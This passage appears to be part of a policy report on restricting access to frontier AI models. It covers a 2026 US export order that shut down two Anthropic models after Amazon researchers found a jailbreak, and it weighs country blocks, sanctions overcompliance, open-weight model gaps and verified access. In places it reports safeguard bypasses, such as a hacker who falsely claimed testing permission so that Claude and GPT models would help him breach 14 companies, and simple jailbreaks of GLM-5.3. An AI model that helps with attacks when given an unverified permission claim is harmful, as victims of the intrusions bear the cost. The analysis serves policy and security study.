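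The order of events helps somewhat to separate the two causes. Anthropic announced its stronger defences on 12 October, and the chip rule took effect on 19 November. If GLM-5.5 was already late by then, the new rule is unlikely to have caused the delay before that date. But Zhipu may have been short of chips under older export controls, and large models are often late for ordinary engineering reasons. The News International also gives no source for its account.

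Moonshot's cancellation of a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's latest chips in Indonesia is more obviously connected to the chip rule. Distillation defences would not give a company a reason to rent fewer chips, and might make it want more.

In general, the effects of the two measures can't be added together. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. Losing either distillation or chips therefore hurts a developer more when it also lacks the other. But Anthropic argues that collecting and training on millions of answers requires advanced chips too, so a shortage may itself reduce distillation. A Chinese developer with plenty of domestic chips would be a better test, because the rental rule would hardly affect it and any new delay would more likely come from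 losing distillation.

The most useful figure so far is an internal forecast by DeepSeek's researchers, reported by The News International. In October, they estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that losing distillation completely could widen the gap to nine months. If they were right, blocking distillation completely, which no provider has achieved, would set DeepSeek back by another three to six months.

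## What happened when the US barred every foreign national from two models?

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 barred every foreign national from two models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, whether or not they were suspected of anything. It therefore didn't depend on identifying suspicious accounts, as Anthropic must do before it can ban a distiller. The order lasted 18 days and was the first known use of US export controls to restrict access to a particular frontier model.

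### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of approved organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

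Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

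The administration and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

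### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. He told it to apply for a licence before exporting either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement turned into a shutdown in five steps:

1. Anthropic needed a licence for any export of the two models, starting immediately.
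2. Commerce treated letting someone use a model as exporting it.
3. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a German in California as well as a German in Berlin.
4. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so any request might have come from someone it could not lawfully serve.
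5. The only way to be sure of obeying the order that evening was to serve nobody.

The table applies the order to six invented users. It uses the definition in the export regulations, which don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign.

| User | Could they use Fable 5 on 11 June? | Did Anthropic need a licence to serve them from 12 June? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Texas | Yes | No |
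| Indian citizen in Texas with permanent residence | Yes | No |
| US citizen in Paris | Yes | Probably, because the order also covered sending the model abroad |
| German engineer in California on a work visa | Yes | Yes |
| British bank employee in London | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Only by evading Anthropic's country block | Yes |

All six lost access. On paper, the order changed least for the user in Shanghai, whom Anthropic already refused to serve. Most of the people it newly excluded were citizens of friendly or neutral countries.

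A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but nothing in an ordinary account shows citizenship. Anthropic had been asking some users for photo ID since April, but many forms of ID, including most American driving licences, don't prove citizenship either.

Business customers make the problem harder because a company may use one API account to pass on requests from thousands of employees and customers, and from software that runs unattended. Even if Anthropic had checked every account holder's passport, it might still not have known who was using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to work out which of their foreign staff and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly, and to look for products that switch automatically to the newest model.

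### Why the government chose nationality

The administration doesn't seem to have wanted a nationality rule at first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Either step would have affected Americans as much as foreigners. Officials may have turned to nationality because export law let them act within hours and they had no comparable power to stop an American company from serving Americans. If so, the worldwide shutdown was close to what they had originally asked for.

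Officials also worried about foreigners in particular. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

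There had been an earlier dispute over Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

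### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about how much this would help an attacker.

The government had a reasonable basis for concern. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Another senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

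Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and gave users none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It added that probably no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later ran the most serious example in Amazon's report on eight other models and reported that all eight could do the same thing. They included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have denied them this ability, since they could have got it from Kimi. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

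Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon had demonstrated, and officials may have feared what a more determined attacker would find next. But the government has not published evidence for its view, and Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their opinion accurately, it is hard to reconcile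 with an emergency that justified a worldwide ban.

Some people suspected that the export order was motivated by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

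### Was the order lawful?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing a different legal basis from the power over weapons of mass destruction that Just Security had described. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

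The second provision concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Danes too. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for restricting every foreign national because of that worry.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the government's authority "plausible", but thought it depended on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three possibilities:

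- **The weights.** Since ordinary users never receive these, a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** Controlling answers that could help with a cyberattack would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them.
- **Any use of the model.** This would cover every foreign user, but it conflicts with Commerce's traditional view of cloud software.

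Lutnick chose the broadest of these, which is also the hardest to defend. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether someone who gets an answer from Fable 5 has received a release of its technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and users receive only Fable's answers.

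The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation is often much more practical than this comparison implies, as the campaigns against Claude have shown, but Commerce would still have to explain why the rule should cover one kind of laborious copying but not the other.

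Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had overreached. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they are meant to govern. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

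Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions about the order and how the government had decided on it. They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and maintained that they didn't need to.

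### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first talks ended two days later without a deal, but the two sides kept negotiating.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, which Axios saw and reported on in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

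After this change, access to Mythos 5 depended on whether someone worked for an organisation the government had approved by name. A French engineer at an approved American company could now use the model, but a French engineer at a French company still couldn't.

Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban on access to Mythos 5. Rozenshtein had warned that barring them might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

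On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had made several changes and promises:

- **A new safeguard.** Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also stopped more harmless programming requests, which Anthropic passed to Opus 4.8 instead.
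- **Earlier access for the government.** Officials would be able to test important new models and their safeguards before release, with help from Anthropic's engineers.
- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic promised staff and computing power for work on AI security.
- **Common standards.** Anthropic would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

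Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the two sides had had such a scale in June, they would have been arguing about the same questions, even if they disagreed about the scores.

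None of these published commitments requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. It is also unclear which of them persuaded the government. Lutnick referred only to the risks the models "now presented", and Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could not establish what specific change led officials to withdraw the order.

The government's influence over releases outlasted the order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request and without an export order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that an executive order signed on 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary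 process.

### How allies and customers reacted

Allied governments got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. US officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than country by country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order blocked it days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to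 The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order may not explain all of that delay, but lifting it didn't restore everyone's access at once.

At the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europeans wouldn't buy American models if someone could "flip the switch" overnight (DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026)). He also led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't learn from the episode and diversify (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)).

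In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. He also saw no ready alternative. The article also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, in which 43% of British organisations said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. Angry statements in June are therefore weak evidence that many customers will leave American providers.

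In the United States, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived cyber defenders of their best tools while China's abilities were advancing quickly.

### What the shutdown tested

The order shows that a government can take a hosted model away from the whole world in an evening. Such a model runs only on computers controlled by its provider and a few cloud companies, so it has a chokepoint, and Anthropic used it to cut off access in less than five hours. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that software has none. The claim about software is true of weights that someone has already downloaded, but not of a hosted model.

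However, that chokepoint doesn't distinguish users by nationality. To readmit only Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship or residence, get its business customers to check theirs, and stop verified users from sharing accounts. It never tried this, so there are no figures from the episode on how many foreigners would have got through or how many Americans would have failed the check.

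Determined users would probably have found ways to get access, as people in China did when Fable 5 came out. A citizenship check would be harder to get around than a country block, but resellers could have tried to recruit Americans to pass it for them, as the North Korean job fraudsters recruited Americans to receive company laptops.

The order also does not show whether denying access to foreigners would have stopped an adversary, because the shutdown kept everyone from using Fable 5 through Anthropic. No public evidence shows that an attack was under way or that the shutdown prevented one. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, Fable 5 would have stayed available to people in the United States with the same weakness in its safeguards. An American criminal or a foreign spy using an American's account could have exploited that weakness.

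## What does a country block cost, and who pays?

Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 lasted 18 days, but a country block usually has no end date. OpenAI, for example, has excluded China since releasing ChatGPT. Most of the people such a block excludes are innocent. Both their loss and the provider's gain from refusing them depend on what else they can use.

### An example with invented numbers

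Suppose a million people in a country want to use a model, and 100 of them are malicious. A country block deters half of the ordinary users and 10 of the malicious ones, and the rest get around it. Account-level detection catches 60 of the malicious users and wrongly bans one ordinary user in 10,000.

| Measure | Malicious users stopped | Innocent people excluded | Innocent people excluded per malicious user stopped |
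|---|---|---|---|
| Country block | 10 | 499,950 | About 50,000 |
| Account-level detection | 60 | About 100 | Fewer than 2 |

Changing the assumptions rarely reverses this result. Even if the block stopped all 100 malicious users, it would exclude about 5,000 innocent people for each one.

But detection still leaves 40 malicious users at work, and a provider might accept a high cost to stop some of them. Providers that block countries also ban accounts, so in practice they have to decide whether a block adds enough to detection. If the two work independently, the addition is:

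extra malicious users stopped = malicious users the block deters × share that detection would have missed

In the example, that is 10 × 40%, or four people. To stop them, the provider excludes almost another 500,000 innocent people. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Extra malicious users stopped by adding a block | Extra innocent people excluded for each one |
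|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | About 125,000 |
| Detection catches only 5 of the 100 | 9.5 | About 53,000 |
| Detection catches 5, and the block deters 50 | 47.5 | About 10,500 |
| 10,000 of the million users are malicious | 400 | About 1,200 |

A country block adds more to bans on named actors when skilled users escape detection. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude and GPT models to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy breaches and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Investigators at the two providers might have noticed more, but legitimate security testing and crime can look the same to a provider.

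However, someone skilled enough to escape detection can probably also use a VPN to get around a country block. The third row applies only to people who are hard to detect but easy to deter. These might include a large company whose requests look like ordinary business, but they wouldn't include a spy.

### When one success is enough

The example so far ignores how much harm each person does. Suppose that losing access costs each innocent person $50 a year, or about $25 million in total. Under the original assumptions, adding a block is worthwhile only if the four extra malicious users it stops would each have caused more than about $6 million of harm that year. A small fraud ring rarely does that much damage, but someone who shuts down a hospital network might.

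For some threats, a single success could be a disaster. Suppose each malicious user who keeps access has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and only the first disaster matters. If the block cuts the number of these users from 40 to 36, the chance of a disaster falls from about 33% to about 30%. That reduction is worth about $27 million, slightly more than the block costs. If the disaster were ten times worse, the reduction would be worth about $270 million, far more than the block costs.

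But the block does less good if the attackers are more capable. If each had a 10% chance of success, the block would reduce the risk of disaster only from 98.5% to 97.7%, because 36 attackers would remain. A block that deterred 90 of the 100 would cut the risk to about 34%. So a grave threat is a much stronger reason for a block that keeps nearly everyone out than for a leaky one.

Banned users often return, and both banned and blocked users can turn to another model, but the analysis so far assumes that a malicious user is stopped for good. Nobody has real values for most of its numbers either. The study of scientific preprints, for instance, found heavy ChatGPT use in blocked countries but couldn't show how many people the blocks had kept out.

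### When companies refuse more people than they have to

A restriction may cut off more people than its drafters intended. Many companies refuse customers whom the law allows them to serve, because serving a forbidden customer risks a large fine, while refusing a permitted one means losing only a sale. This is known as overcompliance.

Iran is the best-documented case. US sanctions prohibit most business with the country, but a general licence from the Treasury exempts tools that ordinary Iranians use to communicate. Any company that meets the licence's conditions can rely on it without applying. Companies often refuse to serve Iranians anyway. *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019) notes that foreign companies blocked the whole country, sometimes even when a waiver existed.

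The digital rights researcher Amir Rashidi said in an interview for the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) that Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean refused to serve Iranians, and that Apple wouldn't accept an Iranian phone number from someone opening an account. He blamed vague rules and the cost of legal advice. Banks were also afraid of breaking sanctions, so Iranians might have no way to pay even for a legal service.

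### How GitHub got a licence

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted users in Iran in July 2019 because of US trade rules, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). It later lifted the restrictions under a specific licence from the Treasury. Unlike a general licence, a specific licence covers only the company that receives it. Rashidi said that getting the licence took two years and occupied lawyers and technical staff. GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (January 2021) that Iranian developers could use all its services, public and private, free and paid.

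GitHub's current rules still bar people on US sanctions lists and certain government officials, and nobody may use the site on behalf of the Iranian government. In effect, GitHub replaced a country block with restrictions on particular people. Its example shows that a company can serve a country's people while refusing its government, though few small companies could afford two years of legal work to do so.

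The licence doesn't seem to have helped Iranians get AI. GitHub's rules bar its AI coding assistant, Copilot, from Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Russia and Belarus without US authorisation. GitHub restored full accounts in Syria and added Copilot there after Washington relaxed sanctions and export controls.

People in places without a licence can lose access to their stored data as well as future use of a service. GitHub believes the law prevents it from letting users under some trade restrictions download or delete their private code. An AI provider that cut off a country without warning could similarly leave customers unable to retrieve saved conversations and files.

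### Exemptions are only a partial remedy

In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the U.S. Treasury expanded its sanctions exemption for Iranians to cover social media and collaboration platforms. The new version, General License D-2, applied to both paid and free services but kept limits on free services for the Iranian government (Gibson Dunn, 2022). In May 2024 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, wrote the exemption into its regulations.

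Campaigners welcomed the change, but the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury’s New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran* (2022) stressed that companies now needed to offer their products. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of unofficial Iranian app stores, reports that access to many services is still limited because technology companies apply the exemption inconsistently. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal remain unavailable in Iran.

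A general-purpose chatbot may not count as a communication tool. A provider that wanted certainty could apply for a specific licence, as GitHub did, but the Treasury has become much less willing to grant them. Since 10 September 2026, it has reviewed applications involving Iran with a "presumption of denial", with exceptions such as risks to life, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) had suspended five general licences, including those for academic exchanges and personal remittances. The exemption for communication tools wasn't among them, but the government could withdraw it too.

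Rashidi thinks poorer Iranians suffer most, because they have neither the money nor the technical knowledge to get around a block. They turn to Iranian services, which the state can monitor. An Iranian app store, for example, can detect whether a phone contains software for evading censorship. And when banks and public offices run on domestic systems, the government can cut off the global internet during protests without disrupting those services. Rashidi campaigns on these issues and described the risks without measuring them.

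AI users in China face a similar problem. If an American provider refuses them, they may use a Chinese chatbot instead, and the Chinese government can order its owner to hand over data. Anthropic cites this power to justify excluding Chinese companies.

### Do these rules discriminate?

A country block treats people as a risk because of where they live, regardless of what they do. In the invented example, more than 99.99% of the people it excludes are innocent. A nationality rule goes further because it still applies to people who move abroad.

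GitHub tries to avoid this objection by judging users' location from evidence such as internet addresses and payment history, and says it doesn't use nationality or ethnicity. This protects an Iranian living in Canada, but makes less difference inside a blocked country, where nearly everyone is a citizen.

Blocks can also cause resentment because companies rarely explain them. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018), a small study, found websites that worked from the United States but not from several places in Africa and Pakistan. It also found that some website operators wanted to block all of Africa. Blocked users saw only that a page didn't work, and the study warns that they may suspect xenophobia even when the operator has a legitimate security concern.

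Anthropic replies that its ownership rule is based on what governments can do, not who people are. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that the company would struggle to refuse wherever it operates and whatever its staff want. On this view, a clean record offers little reassurance because a company may behave well until it receives such an order. A provider that waits for misuse may therefore act too late.

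This argument is good for companies that have something an intelligence service or army would want. It is much weaker for a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay, because the state would gain almost nothing by compelling her. It is weaker still for a Chinese citizen working at a hospital in Paris. The Chinese government might pressure him through his relatives, but an employer can deal with that by vetting people for sensitive jobs. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's ownership rule better than a country block, and hardly supports a nationality ban. It also shows only that a government could compel a company, not how often it does.

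Foreign customers can make the same argument about American companies. In June 2026 the US government compelled Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers within hours, whatever Anthropic's staff wanted. Anthropic could answer that American companies can challenge their government in court and that voters can replace it. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how trustworthy each government is, not just on its power to give orders.

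### What the provider loses

Anthropic expected its ownership rule for companies to cost it the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That figure doesn't include the cost of blocking individual users in China, which would be difficult to estimate because many people who now pay a reseller a fraction of the official price wouldn't pay full price.

Revenue also understates the total loss. Someone who pays $20 a month for a model usually expects to get more than $20 of value from it, and the provider's accounts don't include the difference.

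A provider also can't see what users do after they go elsewhere. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because someone involved asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. If that person had used only an open-weight model on a private computer, OpenAI would not have seen any of their activity.

Users who switch to another model may also face fewer refusals. Anthropic researchers found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards in place (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that safeguards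 barely interfered with tests of two other Chinese open-weight models. A malicious user who switches to such a model because of a block may therefore be harder to see and face fewer refusals, which offsets some of the benefit of blocking them.

### Where the excluded users go

Competitors try to win the customers a provider turns away. When news of OpenAI's block on API traffic from China spread on 25 June 2024, Alibaba and Zhipu immediately posted notices urging developers to switch, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). Lu found that Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and several startups also offered free "moving packages" to transfer customers' software to their own models. Until then, the cost of rewriting that software had been the main obstacle to switching.

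Lu saw a parallel with Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from less than 60% in early 2009 to more than 70% by mid-2010.

In 2024, many developers doubted that Chinese models were good enough. A Chinese technology publication estimated that these models could replace GPT in 80% of common uses, but didn't explain how it got the figure. Lu pointed out that developers had put up with VPNs, intermediaries and unreliable connections to keep using OpenAI's models, which suggests they thought the alternatives were clearly worse.

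The alternatives have improved a great deal since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares when each leading open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model reached the same score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

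Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

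The gap between open-weight and closed models is also wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A few months before Barry's finding, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

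| What was compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months behind closed models can still mean a large difference in ability if those models have just improved sharply. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

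Open-weight models are also cheap. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far.

### What is a few months' delay worth?

A delay of this length barely hinders a fraudster or propagandist, because last spring's models already write good messages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which promotes open models, argues that either open or closed models can handle tasks shorter than eight hours. Closed models can also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open ones catch up about four months later. A block therefore mainly withholds help with those longer tasks.

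Distillers lose more, because an open model can't teach them abilities that it doesn't have yet.

In hacking, the value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model, in August. This is the best evidence that a few months can matter, but finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found. Anthropic gained this time by withholding Mythos from nearly everyone. If it had sold the model everywhere except China, criminals in other countries could have used it immediately.

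When such a delay ends, attackers get the same tools cheaply. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six successive versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation, and similar spending produced no successful attack on Google Chrome. They advise software companies to deliver fixes faster or keep them private until delivery. A delay is most valuable if companies use it to make changes like these.

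Nathan Lambert has argued that the delay mattered less than Anthropic suggested. In October 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, because the leak would have accelerated hacking rather than created a new kind of danger. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Even if he is right, slowing the acceleration can help defenders who are already struggling to keep up.

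A block can also keep users a few months behind for as long as it lasts, because by the time open models catch up with one closed model, providers may have released a better one. That lag matters in a contest between hackers and defenders, but not to users for whom an older model is good enough.

Innocent people also lose less when they have good substitutes. A student in Shanghai who can use Kimi K3.1 Pro loses much less than one who had no good alternative to ChatGPT in early 2023. The example's figure of $50 a year might now be too high for her, though it could be far too low for a researcher who needs the strongest model.

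Banning named actors has the same limit. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and thinks the Ethiopian hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a hacker's own computer. Closing his Claude account would delay him no longer than blocking all of Ethiopia would.

Each account ban affects few innocent people, so a provider can keep banning accounts as offenders return. Uren compares similar repeated police action against cybercriminals to mowing a lawn. After police disrupted three criminal hacking tools, all three were back within about six months, but the criminals' customers had to spend time and effort adapting, and police later disrupted some of the same tools again. A country block, by contrast, excludes everyone it deters for as long as it lasts, even after its intended targets have found another model.

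## Would it be better to admit only verified users?

The young man in Ethiopia who used Claude to hack at least 14 companies claimed to have permission to test their security. A chatbot can't easily check such a claim, but the company that runs it can. Under verified access, a provider lets everyone use a model for ordinary work and unlocks its most dangerous abilities only for users it has approved.

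Admitting only verified users can exclude far fewer innocent people than a country block. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users in the previous section's invented country want advanced help with hacking, and that 9,900 of them are security professionals and 100 are malicious. All of them apply, and the provider refuses 80 of the malicious users and, by mistake, 5% of the professionals. It turns away about six innocent people for each malicious user it stops, compared with about 50,000 for the country block. If half of the professionals never applied, about 65 innocent people would go without that help for each malicious user stopped.

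The other 990,000 users lose nothing if the provider can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. But the 20 malicious users who get approved now have a model with weaker safeguards than the public version, so each mistaken approval can do more harm.

### Project Glasswing

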